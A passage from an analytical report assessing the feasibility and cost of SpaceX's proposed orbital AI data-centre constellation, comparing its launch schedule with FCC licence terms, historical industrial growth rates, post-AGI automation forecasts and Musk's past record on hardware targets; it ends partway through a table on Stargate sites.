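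Launching 1 GW a year is therefore conceivable under today's approvals, some years after 2027. Launching 10 GW a year would take about seven times as many flights as regulators have approved. SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that its final goal of 100 GW a year "will require thousands of launches per year".

### What the licence allows

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links in the United States, authorised SpaceX to deploy up to one million computing satellites, a constellation SpaceX calls Starmind. One million AI1 satellites would have a total capacity of 120 to 150 GW. At 100 GW a year, SpaceX would take 14 to 18 months to launch them.

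The FCC's order, DA 26-1273, sets four deadlines, which Marcia Smith lists. The capacities and launch rates below are calculated from AI1's 120–150 kW and exclude replacements for retired satellites.

| Deadline | Satellites deployed | Capacity | Launch rate needed since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | Under 0.001 GW | Almost none |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 12–15 GW | 6–8 GW a year |
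| November 2038 | 500,000 | 60–75 GW | 16–20 GW a year |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120–150 GW | 30–38 GW a year |

On Musk's schedule, SpaceX would have launched about 290,000 to 360,000 AI1s by the end of 2029, six years before the FCC requires 100,000. Even in the last two years before the 2040 deadline, the required launch rate is little more than a third of 100 GW a year.

These deadlines are minimum requirements, not a forecast of what SpaceX will do. FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) records that SpaceX asked to be exempted from all such deadlines and from the bond that satellite operators can forfeit if they fail to deploy. The FCC set deadlines but, as Canales reports, required no bond under new rules.

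The figure of one million is also a poor guide to SpaceX's real plans. 胡 points out that operators sometimes apply for more satellites than they intend to launch, to keep their design options open. Newsweek reports that the authorisation doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch all the satellites it covers.

A million satellites would also be too few for SpaceX's goal of launching 100 GW a year. Replacing a million AI1s every five years would mean launching only 24–30 GW a year, so SpaceX would need either much larger satellites or a licence for many more satellites.

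The FCC also restricted altitude. SpaceX applied for orbits between 500 and 2,000 km, and the FCC allowed six groups of orbits between 500 and 1,002 km. According to Canales, the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris only below 600 km, while SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all the satellites higher. SpaceX will presumably need further approval before it can use most of the orbits in its licence. Altitude matters because thin air drags dead satellites down fairly quickly from low orbits, while those near 1,000 km can stay up for centuries.

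Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse the licence. The FCC rejected their petitions and ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. It also declined to judge whether orbital data centres make commercial sense. Canales, who once worked at Viasat, concludes that SpaceX will launch a pilot fleet at most. The evidence on launches supports this conclusion for the next few years, but less strongly for the late 2030s.

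### Room in the sunlit orbits

Nishball and colleagues cite estimates that low orbit as a whole can hold between about 100,000 and more than a million satellites, depending on how far apart they must stay and how much collision risk is acceptable. Dawn-dusk orbits are a small part of that space. A satellite between 500 and 1,000 km up must cross the equator at an angle of about 97 to 99 degrees to stay in step with the Sun, and at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time to stay over the line between day and night.

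A ring around the Earth at an altitude of 750 km is about 45,000 km long, so it would hold 4,500 satellites spaced 10 km apart. A million satellites would fill about 220 such rings, which would be a little over 2 km apart if stacked between 500 and 1,002 km. SpaceX could tilt some of the rings slightly to make more room, but their paths would then cross near the poles.

Launching 100 GW a year would eventually require 3.3 to 4.2 million AI1s. If one in a hundred failed and could no longer steer, there would be more than 30,000 dead satellites, about three times the total number SpaceX has in orbit today.

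SpaceX's application also included orbits tilted at 30 degrees to the equator, which have more room but pass through the Earth's shadow. If a satellite is in sunlight only 60% of the time, it needs about 1,000 m² of solar array instead of 600 m² to run its computers constantly at 150 kW. It also needs much larger batteries, which make it heavier and more expensive to launch.

Points farther from Earth offer constant sunlight and plenty of space. The best known is about 1.5 million km away, on the line between the Earth and the Sun. A signal takes about ten seconds to get there and back, which Nishball and colleagues consider far too long for users. The delay might be acceptable for training, but getting there takes more fuel per tonne than reaching low orbit.

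### Repairs, radiation and five-year lifetimes

Every year, 3–6% of the AI chips in a data centre on the ground fail in ways that need a technician, according to Nishball and colleagues. If chips fail at the same rate in orbit and nobody can repair them, the share still working after five years is:

0.97⁵ ≈ 86% or 0.94⁵ ≈ 73%

The satellites would lose about 7–14% of their computing capacity, averaged over the five years. The loss could be larger, because one broken part sometimes disables several chips. It could be smaller if SpaceX ran new chips hard before launch, so that the weakest failed on the ground. Repair robots could also reduce the loss, but they would have to reach thousands of satellites.

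Fast particles from the Sun and deep space can also corrupt a calculation or permanently damage a chip. Shielding blocks some of this radiation but adds weight. Nishball and colleagues include radiation outages and spare chips in their cost model, which together raise the cost of usable computing by 26% in orbit, compared with 5% on the ground.

The short working life has a larger effect on cost. AI chips on the ground also go out of date within several years, but their owner can replace them and keep the building, cooling and power equipment, which Nishball and colleagues expect to last 15 years. In orbit, the solar array and radiators are lost with the chips after five years. This is the main reason that, in their model, everything except the computers costs about eight times as much to build in orbit as on the ground, but 17 to 18 times as much per month.

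Retired satellites would also need disposal. At a steady launch rate of 100 GW a year, about 1,800 to 2,300 AI1s would retire every day, or about a million tonnes a year. Most retired satellites in low orbit burn up in the atmosphere. The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on space policy, has asked for a review of the atmospheric effects at such a scale. SpaceX wanted permission to leave some dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun, but the FCC postponed that decision.

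### What computing in orbit costs

Nishball and colleagues find that computing in orbit costs more than four times as much as computing on the ground in 2026. They compare two identical clusters of 16 B300 chips:

| | In orbit | On the ground | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build and launch | $4.1 million | $1.4 million | 2.9 |
| The same, per GW | $134 billion | $46 billion | 2.9 |
| Cost per chip per hour | $8.64 | $2.37 | 3.6 |
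| Cost per chip per hour, with outages and spares | $10.91 | $2.49 | 4.4 |

The ratio rises from 2.9 to 3.6 mainly because of the five-year life, then to 4.4 because of failures and radiation. At these costs, launching 100 GW a year would take $13.4 trillion a year, or about 11% of world output.

Building a gigawatt of computers in orbit costs about $88 billion more than building it on the ground, and free solar power makes up for little of this. On the ground, the electricity costs at most about $2.1 billion a year, or $10.5 billion over five years, even with expensive on-site generation.

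An orbital data centre would also fail to pay for itself at ordinary rents. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt a year, it would earn about $62 billion per gigawatt over its five-year life, less than half its cost. At the $30–50 billion a year that SpaceX charges for computers at short notice, it would recover its cost in 2.7 to 4.5 years if those rents lasted and the satellites kept working.

SpaceX's answer is that launches will become much cheaper. It envisions costs of about $250 per kilogram on Starship. Together with its assumption about weight, this would transform the cost of launching a gigawatt:

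| Launch cost per GW | At $1,600 per kg | At $250 per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kW per tonne | About $53 billion | About $8 billion |
| 100 kW per tonne | $16 billion | $2.5 billion |

If SpaceX achieves both, launching a gigawatt will cost about a twentieth as much as building one on the ground. But even with free launches, the cluster in orbit would cost $2.5 million, 1.8 times as much as the one on the ground. The satellite itself also has to become much cheaper, particularly its radiators and solar array. SpaceX may have its best chance here, since it already builds more satellites than anyone else and plans to make its own solar cells at the new Texas factory.

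In SemiAnalysis's base case, these costs fall enough that orbital computing is only about 30% more expensive than computing on the ground by the early 2030s and costs the same in about 2040. That case is optimistic because it assumes that engineers largely solve the radiation and reliability problems by around 2040 and that demand for AI stays very strong. In the "Elon Musk case", orbital and ground costs nearly match by the early 2030s because building on the ground becomes harder and more expensive.

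Canales reviewed four independent cost models, in which orbital computing costs roughly 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as computing on the ground. These multiples are lower than SemiAnalysis's figure for 2026. Musk predicts that space will be the cheapest place for AI by early 2029, about a decade earlier than in SemiAnalysis's base case.

In its share-sale documents, SpaceX claims to be the only company with "a commercially viable path" to orbital AI computing at scale, according to CNA. But it has warned investors that its plans may never become commercially viable (Via Satellite, 2026, citing Reuters).

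SpaceX could launch some satellites even at a high cost. If AI companies had money and chips but lacked the power or buildings to use them on the ground, they might pay several times the usual price for computing in orbit. Satellites wouldn't ease a chip shortage, because they need the same chips. Nishball and colleagues think the first large orbital data centres could appear around 2030. Under Musk's schedule, SpaceX would already be launching 100 GW a year by then.

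## How long other industries took to grow tenfold

Solar power is one of the fastest-growing energy industries on record. Its yearly installations passed 1 GW in 2004, 10 GW in 2010 and 100 GW in 2017. A few industries have grown tenfold in a year, most of them during the Second World War. They all started very small, and none of those that made heavy goods grew tenfold again as quickly.

### Choosing the cases

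Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class. The choice of cases largely decides the result, so it helps to fix the rule for choosing them first. A case counts here if its record measures physical output per year and covers the years before and after a tenfold rise.

The first condition matches Musk's targets, which are rates of adding capacity. It excludes revenue, user numbers and totals built up over many years. The second condition makes it possible to see whether the growth continued, and excludes a product's first months, when going from one unit to ten is easy.

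The figures should also cover a whole country's production or the whole world's, because a single buyer can grow much faster than the industry that supplies it. Vietnam had 0.1 GW of solar power in 2018, according to Volker Quaschning's *Global photovoltaic capacity installations*. It added about 5 GW in 2019, more than fifty times as much as in any earlier year, then 11 GW in 2020 and 1 GW in 2021. World installations grew by about 5% in 2019, so Vietnam's growth that year came mostly from taking a larger share of the panels that factories already made.

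This rule favours fast growth because it excludes industries that stalled before growing tenfold. The typical new industry therefore grows more slowly than the cases below.

The tables compare periods of different lengths by their tenfold time, which is ln 10 / ln g for a yearly growth factor of g. Solar installations, for example, rose from 1.13 GW in 2004 to 17 GW in 2010:

g = (17 / 1.13)^(1/6) ≈ 1.57

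ln 10 / ln 1.57 ≈ 5.1 years

### Peacetime industries

The solar figures below up to 2009 are the differences between consecutive yearly totals from Volker Quaschning. Later solar figures come from de l'Epine (2026), *14th Snapshot of Global PV Markets*. The wind figures come from Earth Policy Institute's *The Great Transition* up to 2005 and from the industry's trade body, GWEC (2026), for 2023. The other rows use rounded, widely published totals, so their tenfold times could be off by a year or so.

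| Yearly output | Period | Start | End | Growth per year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels installed, world | 1999–2004 | 0.10 GW | 1.13 GW | 1.6-fold | 4.8 years |
| | 2004–2010 | 1.13 GW | 17 GW | 1.6-fold | 5.1 years |
| | 2010–2017 | 17 GW | 103 GW | 1.3-fold | 9.0 years |
| | 2017–2025 | 103 GW | 698 GW | 1.3-fold | 9.6 years |
| Wind turbines installed, world | 1983–1995 | 0.12 GW | 1.3 GW | 1.2-fold | 12 years |
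| | 1995–2005 | 1.3 GW | 11.5 GW | 1.2-fold | 11 years |
| | 2005–2023 | 11.5 GW | 116.5 GW | 1.1-fold | 18 years |
| Electric cars sold, world | 2012–2017 | 0.12 million | 1.2 million | 1.6-fold | 5 years |
| | 2017–2022 | 1.2 million | 10 million | 1.5-fold | 5 years |
| Batteries for electric cars, world | 2018–2024 | 100 GWh | 900 GWh | 1.4-fold | 6 years |
| Satellites launched, world | 2013–2022 | 210 | 2,500 | 1.3-fold | 8 years |
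| Power plants added, China | 2004–2025 | 50 GW | 540 GW | 1.1-fold | 20 years |

Three industries in the table had a second tenfold rise at about the same speed as the first. Solar's lasted from 1999 to 2010, electric cars' from 2012 to 2022, and wind's from 1983 to 2005. Growth then slowed in all three. Electric-car sales, for example, only about doubled in the three years after 2022. It is too early to know whether batteries, satellites and China's power plants will follow the same pattern.

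Solar is the most useful comparison because its yearly installations have passed the same milestones as Musk's schedule. The third tenfold rise, from 100 GW to a terawatt a year, is taking much longer than the first two. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* forecasts that installations will fall 8% in 2026, mainly because China has changed its policies. This would be the first fall in over 20 years. De l'Epine thinks installations can't reach a terawatt a year until markets such as Africa and Latin America develop.

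If installations do fall by 8% in 2026 and then grow by 16% a year, as they did in 2025, they will reach a terawatt a year in 2029. That would be 12 years after they passed 100 GW and 25 years after they passed 1 GW. Musk's schedule, extended by one more tenfold step, would go from 1 GW to a terawatt in three years.

The solar numbers are partly estimates. De l'Epine classes 535 of the 698 GW as confirmed, 73 GW as estimated and 90 GW as an "expert guess", since many countries don't register all their panels. If only the confirmed capacity existed, the most recent tenfold increase would have taken about 11 years instead of 9.6.

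One year of fast growth is weak evidence about the next. Solar installations grew 2.8-fold in 2004 and 2.7-fold in 2008, but at most 1.3-fold in each following year. Spain added about 3 GW in 2008, nearly half the world total, and almost nothing in 2009.

The table leaves out an early boom and bust in wind power. Yearly additions rose from 15 MW in 1981 to 390 MW in 1984, a 26-fold rise in three years, and nearly all of it was in the United States. They fell to 130 MW by 1988 and didn't pass their earlier peak until 1993. Offshore wind later followed a similar pattern. The world added about 1 GW in 2011 and 21 GW in 2021, when Chinese developers rushed to finish projects before a subsidy ended. Additions fell by more than half the next year, and GWEC counts 9.3 GW in 2025.

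Yearly sales of AI chips, measured in gigawatts, have grown tenfold about every 2.6 years, faster than anything in the table. But much of this growth came from wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and computers, and few of those are left to divert. The fastest industries in history also grew by taking over existing capacity. AI's growth so far is therefore weak evidence that peacetime industries are the wrong comparison for it.

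### Tenfold in a year

The next table shows the fast cases, again from rounded, widely published totals.

| Yearly output | Start | Later output | Tenfold time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | 5,900 in 1939 | 86,000 in 1943 | 3.4 years | Grew 1.1-fold in 1944, then fell |
| US merchant ships, mostly Liberty ships by 1943 | 1.1 million tons of cargo capacity in 1941 | 19 million tons in 1943 | 1.6 years | Fell in 1944 |
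| US tanks | 331 in 1940 | 4,050 in 1941 | 0.9 years | Grew 6-fold in 1942 and 1.2-fold in 1943, then fell |
| US synthetic rubber | 22,000 tons in 1942 | 230,000 tons in 1943 | 1 year | Grew 3.3-fold in 1944 and 1.1-fold in 1945 |
| US penicillin | 21 billion units in 1943 | 1,663 billion units in 1944 | 0.5 years | Grew 4-fold in 1945 |
| Covid vaccinations, world | 3 million doses a day in January 2021 | Over 30 million a day in June 2021 | 0.4 years | Levelled off within weeks, then fell |

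So tenfold growth in a year is possible, even for something as heavy as a tank. Could SpaceX do the same with satellites?

Tank production grew so quickly because the United States already had an enormous car industry. It built more than three million cars in 1941, before the government stopped civilian production and turned the factories over to weapons. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report, Denain and Rivière (2026) calculate that tank production grew 4.47-fold a year on average during the mobilisation, which matches the rise from 331 tanks in 1940 to about 29,500 in 1943. Growth slowed from twelvefold in 1941 to sixfold in 1942 and 1.2-fold in 1943.

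AI hardware makers no longer have a large, idle related industry of this kind to draw on. A company that starts by launching 1 GW of computers a year could perhaps get the chips for 10 GW by outbidding its rivals. Reaching 100 GW would take several times the AI industry's whole output in 2025, so someone would have to build more factories first.

Synthetic rubber is closer to that situation, because the country had almost no plants to convert. Denain and Rivière write that building the industry from near zero took four years, even with massive government spending. Production grew tenfold in one year in the middle of that period, when plants the government had ordered earlier all began producing. Chip production could make a similar jump if enough factories opened together, but they would have to be under construction already.

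Penicillin came closest to two tenfold rises in a row. Output grew 79-fold in 1944 and more than 300-fold over two years. Two things made this easier than building satellites. One is the size of the product. A million units of pure penicillin weigh about 0.6 grams, so the entire American output of 1945 contained roughly four tonnes of the drug:

6.8 trillion units × 0.6 g per million units ≈ 4.1 tonnes

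The Covid vaccines also required little active material. A standard dose of Pfizer's contains 30 micrograms of RNA, so nine billion of them would contain about 270 kilograms. Launching 1 GW of computing a year, by contrast, means putting 10,000 tonnes into orbit annually, even at SpaceX's own figure for satellite weight.

Penicillin makers also learned to get far more of the drug from each litre of mould broth by finding better strains and feeding them better. AI chips are becoming more efficient too, but that doesn't help meet a target set in gigawatts.

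Recent emergencies have produced slower growth. Denain and Rivière find that American and European output of artillery shells was flat before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and grew 1.7-fold a year afterwards. At that rate, output takes 4.3 years to grow tenfold, even though shells are a fairly simple product and governments badly wanted them. Soviet tank production in the Second World War grew 1.9-fold a year, or tenfold in 3.6 years.

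In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, a sudden jump in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying this to AI's 2.4-fold growth would give 3.4- to 5.3-fold a year, and growing tenfold would take 1.4 to 1.9 years. But this probably counts the jump in demand twice, because AI companies have been buying every advanced chip they can get since 2023, and the 2.4 already reflects that.

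### What energy researchers found

In 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who both worked for the oil company Shell, published two "laws" of energy growth in Nature. Under the first law, as restated in slides from the National Academies, a new energy technology grows exponentially for a few decades until it is "material", which usually means it supplies about 1% of the world's energy. In the twentieth century this growth was about tenfold per decade, or 26% a year (1.26^10 ≈ 10). Under the second law, growth becomes roughly linear once the technology is material.

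Growth slows partly because power plants and other energy equipment last for decades. Only a few percent of the old equipment needs replacing in any year, which limits the market for new equipment, however good it is. A company that expanded its factories fast enough to replace everything in ten years would have few orders after that, because the new equipment would not need replacing yet.

Wind followed the first law closely until 2005, growing tenfold every 11 to 12 years. Solar grew faster. Its total capacity took five years to rise tenfold, from 4.1 GW in 2005 to about 40 GW in 2010, and seven years to do so again, reaching 411 GW in 2017. The 26% growth rate therefore describes older technologies, and a mass-produced one can grow faster. Solar panels are small and identical, so factories can make them by the million. AI servers and satellites share this advantage over dams and nuclear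 plants.

The second law is harder for AI to escape because it concerns size. Yearly spending on AI data centres would be about 0.4% of world output at 10 GW a year and 4% at 100 GW a year. If industries tend to slow once they are large compared with the system around them, AI's growth should slow somewhere between 10 and 100 GW a year.

In *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022) asked how fast electrolysis could grow if governments treated it as an emergency. Electrolysis uses electricity to split water and make hydrogen. The world had about 0.6 GW of electrolysis capacity in 2021, and climate plans called for 6,000 to 8,000 times as much by 2050.

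They assumed that growth follows an S-shaped curve:

growth per year = k × C × (1 − C / Cmax)

C is the installed capacity, Cmax is the ceiling set by demand, and k is the growth rate when the technology is new. The term in brackets is close to 1 at first, which gives exponential growth. When capacity reaches half the ceiling, the term falls to 0.5, which halves the percentage growth rate.

Odenweller and colleagues based their estimate of ordinary growth on wind and solar capacity between 1995 and 2010, the best years for both. The worldwide average was 39% a year, or tenfold in seven years. They based their estimate of emergency growth on 11 cases, including American aircraft and Liberty ships, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail, smartphones and internet hosts. These averaged 126% a year, or tenfold in 2.8 years.

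In this collection, only American production in the Second World War grew more than 100% a year, and some wartime cases passed 300%, or fourfold a year. Odenweller and colleagues left out Covid vaccinations because they grew so much faster than everything else. Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C?*, a guest article on the study, describes doubling capacity every year as unprecedented for energy technologies.

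Even 126% is a generous forecast for AI. Odenweller and colleagues picked the cases for their unusually fast growth, and the figure describes only the early part of each curve. Growth in most of the cases is also measured in totals, while Musk's targets are for yearly additions. On an S-shaped curve, additions stop growing when the total is halfway to its ceiling, but the total keeps rising for years.

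### The orbital schedule at three speeds

The table shows how much computing SpaceX would be launching a year at the end of 2030, at three growth rates, if it reaches its first target of 1 GW a year at the end of 2027. Reaching that target on time is very unlikely, given how rarely Starship has flown, but a delay would make every date below later by the same amount. Doubling is faster than solar grew over any period in the table of peacetime industries, and 3.3-fold is the recent growth in worldwide sales of AI computing capacity.

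| Growth per year | Launch rate at end of 2030 | Launched in 2028–2030 | Rate reaches 100 GW a year | Rate reaches 1 TW a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 GW a year | 10 GW | August 2034 | December 2037 |
| 3.3-fold | 36 GW a year | 29 GW | November 2031 | October 2033 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 GW a year | 434 GW | December 2029 | December 2030 |

The end-of-2030 rates are the growth factors cubed (2³ = 8, 3.3³ ≈ 36 and 10³ = 1,000). The third column is the area under each growth curve.

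Differences in the yearly growth rate compound, so after three years the tenfold path is 28 times higher than the 3.3-fold path and 125 times higher than the doubling path. At 100 Starship flights per gigawatt, the doubling path would need 800 flights a year by the end of 2030, the 3.3-fold path about 3,600, and the tenfold path 100,000, or one every five minutes.

Even the middle row is optimistic, because growth in gigawatts has been closer to 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, SpaceX would be launching 14 GW a year at the end of 2030. The growth rates in the emergency cases of Odenweller and colleagues would give about 12 GW a year, and the average rate for wind and solar would give less than 3 GW.

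American tank production grew 89-fold in the three years after 1940, under a government that had closed down civilian car production. This is the fastest three-year growth in heavy manufacturing listed here. The same growth would bring SpaceX to 89 GW a year at the end of 2030, which is slightly less than the "maybe 100 gigawatts" Musk aspires to, and a year later.

The first step, growing from 1 to 10 GW a year in one year, would have some precedent in the early growth of tanks and synthetic rubber, since 1 GW is small compared with the industry's total output. But even 1 GW is expensive. A gigawatt of solar panels cost less than $10 billion to install in 2004, while a gigawatt of computers in orbit costs about $134 billion at 2026 prices. At that price, tenfold growth would raise annual spending from $134 billion to more than a trillion dollars.

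### Could AI speed up industry itself?

All the industries above depended on human workers, and the number of people who could train welders, design factories and negotiate with suppliers grew slowly. If AI and robots could do all of that work, past growth might be a poor guide. This is the main objection to using historical base rates for AI, and several researchers have worked it out in detail.

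Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from an AI that can do any cognitive work a person can do at a competitive cost, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Binder argues that such a system could also control robots, and that the robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who earns $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks:

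$30,000 / ($30 × 24 × 7) ≈ 6 weeks

Binder then asks how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers. Binder uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the machines and buildings each industry owns. A method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann is then used to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together while producing enough to supply one another.

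A fully automated economy could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories need extra workers to run them.

Binder answers several objections to the estimate, which does not depend on new technology. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow about twentyfold before labor ran short. Mining is about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would matter little. Laws could slow the adoption of robots in one country, but other countries would have a strong incentive to allow them.

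This argument makes a terawatt a year more plausible in the long run, but it doesn't produce tenfold growth in a year. Even something that doubles every year takes 3.3 years to grow tenfold. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months, which means it would grow tenfold in about five and a half years. One that gave up fossil fuels would take nearly two years to double and more than six to grow tenfold. AI hardware is already growing faster than any of these rates. Automation would mainly help AI keep growing after it had become too large for today's economy to supply.

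Growth would also start slowly. Binder expects total economic output to take several years to double after AGI arrives, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Electricity generation, which AI data centres depend on heavily, would double in about four years and again in another two, growing fourfold in six years.

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, think growth could become much faster than this. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

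The argument for acceleration is that factories usually get cheaper to build and run as manufacturers gain experience, so each doubling of the number of robots should be quicker than the last. Forethought's earlier piece, *The Industrial Explosion*, estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

We can use this to work out when tenfold growth would begin. Suppose robots double once a year at first, and their growth rate doubles after every n doublings. The first n doublings take n years, and the next n take half as long. After that, robots double four times a year, which is sixteenfold growth. Reaching that rate takes a year and a half from the start of full automation if n is 1, and seven and a half years if n is 5. So tenfold growth in a year is possible on Forethought's assumptions, but only after robots have been running the factories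 for some time.

Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory must generate the energy to build its own copy, panels included, before it can double. A solar panel typically takes around a year to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. Better panels would shorten this, and a factory could burn gas in the meantime, but an industry that relied on today's panels couldn't double every few weeks. Binder's slower estimate for an economy without fossil fuels is consistent with this.

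The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables show what each industry needs but not whether a particular supplier, such as the only company that makes EUV machines, could teach its work to robots quickly.

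Timing is the biggest problem for Musk's schedule. In August 2026 Binder wrote that current AI systems were not close to AGI, and that nobody knew whether it would arrive in 2030 or 2050. Others expect it much sooner, but even if AGI arrived tomorrow, the robots would still have to be built.

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière call that pace anomalous, because so few are made and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Industrial robot arms, which already do useful work, took about eight years to double.

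Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Robots also need precise gears called reducers at every major joint, and today's suppliers make enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière find it plausible that aggressive expansion would raise production from about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to 5–10 million by the end of 2030. That would be growth of 2.9- to 3.7-fold a year, even though humanoids are much easier to make than advanced chips.

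Their estimate assumes that humans run the expansion. They expect robots that build robots to matter only after the first few waves of production, around 2030 or later. On Musk's schedule, SpaceX should already be launching 100 GW a year by then, so automated industry can't do much to help it reach 10 or 100 GW.

It matters far more for the terawatt. Building a terawatt of data centres a year on the ground would cost about 42% of today's world output. If physical output were ten times as large, it would take about 4%, the same share that 100 GW a year would take now. Suppose the first doubling after AGI takes four years and each later one takes a year. Output would then be ten times today's about six years after AGI arrives:

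4 + log₂(10 / 2) ≈ 6.3 years

A terawatt a year would become affordable on those terms in about 2034 if AGI arrives in 2028, or about 2046 if it arrives in 2040. The 2034 date could be somewhat earlier if Forethought is right about learning.

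## How often announced targets have been met

Musk's companies have usually reached his hardware targets, but late. In the eight cases below, they typically took about 1.7 times as long as promised. The worst delays involved Starship, the rocket his orbital schedule depends on. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had passed its 2029 target of 10 GW in the United States. At the time, about 0.3 GW was running at the main sites.

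### Musk's past targets

The table covers five programmes: Tesla's total car output, its Model 3, Starship, the Starlink satellite network and the first Colossus data centre. Each involved making, launching or building hardware, and for each, Musk or his company gave a date for a definite result. Three programmes have two rows because each had two well-known targets. The table leaves out self-driving software, where Musk's predictions have been much further off.

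The promises come from Tesla's shareholder letters and from widely reported talks and remarks to investors. Dates are rounded to the month, and a target for a whole year counts as due in December. The ratio is the number of months the company took divided by the number it promised, both counted from the announcement.

| Target | Announced | Promised for | Reached | Months promised | Months taken | Ratio |
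|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: 500,000 cars a year | Feb 2014 | Dec 2020 | Dec 2020 | 82 | 82 | 1.0 |
| The same, brought forward | May 2016 | Dec 2018 | Dec 2020 | 31 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Model 3: 5,000 a week | Feb 2017 | Dec 2017 | June 2018 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Model 3: 10,000 a week | Feb 2017 | Dec 2018 | Dec 2020, counting the Model Y | 22 | 46 | 2.1 |
| Starship: reach orbit | Sept 2019 | March 2020 | Sept 2026 | 6 | 84 | 14 |
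| Starship: a dozen flights | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | May 2026 | 13 | 54 | 4.2 |
| Starlink: first service | Jan 2015 | Jan 2020 | Oct 2020 | 60 | 69 | 1.2 |
| Colossus: 100,000 chips running | May 2024 | Autumn 2025 | Sept 2024 | 17 | 4 | 0.2 |

The first two rows describe the same achievement. Tesla originally planned to make 500,000 cars in 2020. In 2016, with hundreds of thousands of orders for the Model 3, it brought the date forward to 2018. It made about 255,000 cars in 2018 and 510,000 in 2020, so it met its original target on time but was two years late for the revised one.

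Tesla's Model 3 targets are the closest match to Musk's orbital schedule, because Tesla aimed for one production rate and then a higher one. The first target slipped by six months and the second by two years.

Starship took longest. On 28 September 2019 Musk said SpaceX would try to reach orbit in less than six months. It reached orbit exactly seven years later, 14 times the six months he gave. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the technical delay, because from March 2024 SpaceX deliberately flew some tests just short of orbit. If the first of those flights counts as a success, the ratio is 9. In November 2021 Musk hoped for about a dozen Starship flights in 2022. Starship didn't fly that year, and its 12th flight took place in May 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

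Colossus was a year early. Musk reportedly told investors that the cluster would be running by autumn 2025, but SpaceX reports that the first part took 122 days to build. Even if some of the chips lacked enough power until the end of 2024, the ratio of actual to promised time would be only 0.4. SpaceX's AI business had an empty factory to put the chips in, and Nvidia was already making them in large numbers. Starship, by contrast, was an unprecedented rocket with new engines.

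Musk's targets have also been accurate for rockets that SpaceX already flies routinely. In 2022 he aimed for 60 Falcon launches, and SpaceX made 61. Orbital data centres are much more like Starship in 2019, when it was still in development, than Falcon in 2022.

Targets that Musk has never reached have no ratio, so the table makes his record look better than it is. In 2017 he hoped to land cargo on Mars in 2022, but SpaceX has yet to send any. In 2020 he wanted Tesla to make 20 million cars a year by 2030. Tesla made 1.85 million in 2023 and fewer in each of the next two years. In 2024 it dropped the goal from its yearly impact report. Going from 500,000 cars a year to 20 million in ten years would have required growth of only 45% a year.

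### Stargate: secured, built and running

OpenAI announced Stargate, its data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank, in January 2025. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's original commitment as "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had already passed 10 GW and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days.

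Securing capacity means signing agreements for it. According to Evertiq's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025), the partners had nearly 7 GW planned in September 2025 and aimed for the full 10 GW by the end of that year. If the total was only a little over 10 GW in late April 2026, it was still around 7 GW in late January, so OpenAI missed the end-of-2025 target by a few months.

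A week before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI put Stargate's operating capacity at only 0.3 GW, all of it at Abilene. Epoch AI had first estimated 0.6 GW, but halved this after Oracle revealed that only 200 MW of IT power was operating. Two buildings that looked finished in satellite images in March were not yet running. Epoch AI expected Stargate's seven American sites to exceed 9 GW by 2029.

Abilene has since grown fourfold. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around the start of November, bringing the total to 824 MW, or about 1.2 GW of facility power. Oracle gave no date for them, so Epoch AI based its estimate on how long an earlier building took. If that is right, Abilene met the promise to complete all 1.2 GW in 2026, which heise online reported in *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta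 in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*.

| Stargate site | Planned facility power | Completion expected by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
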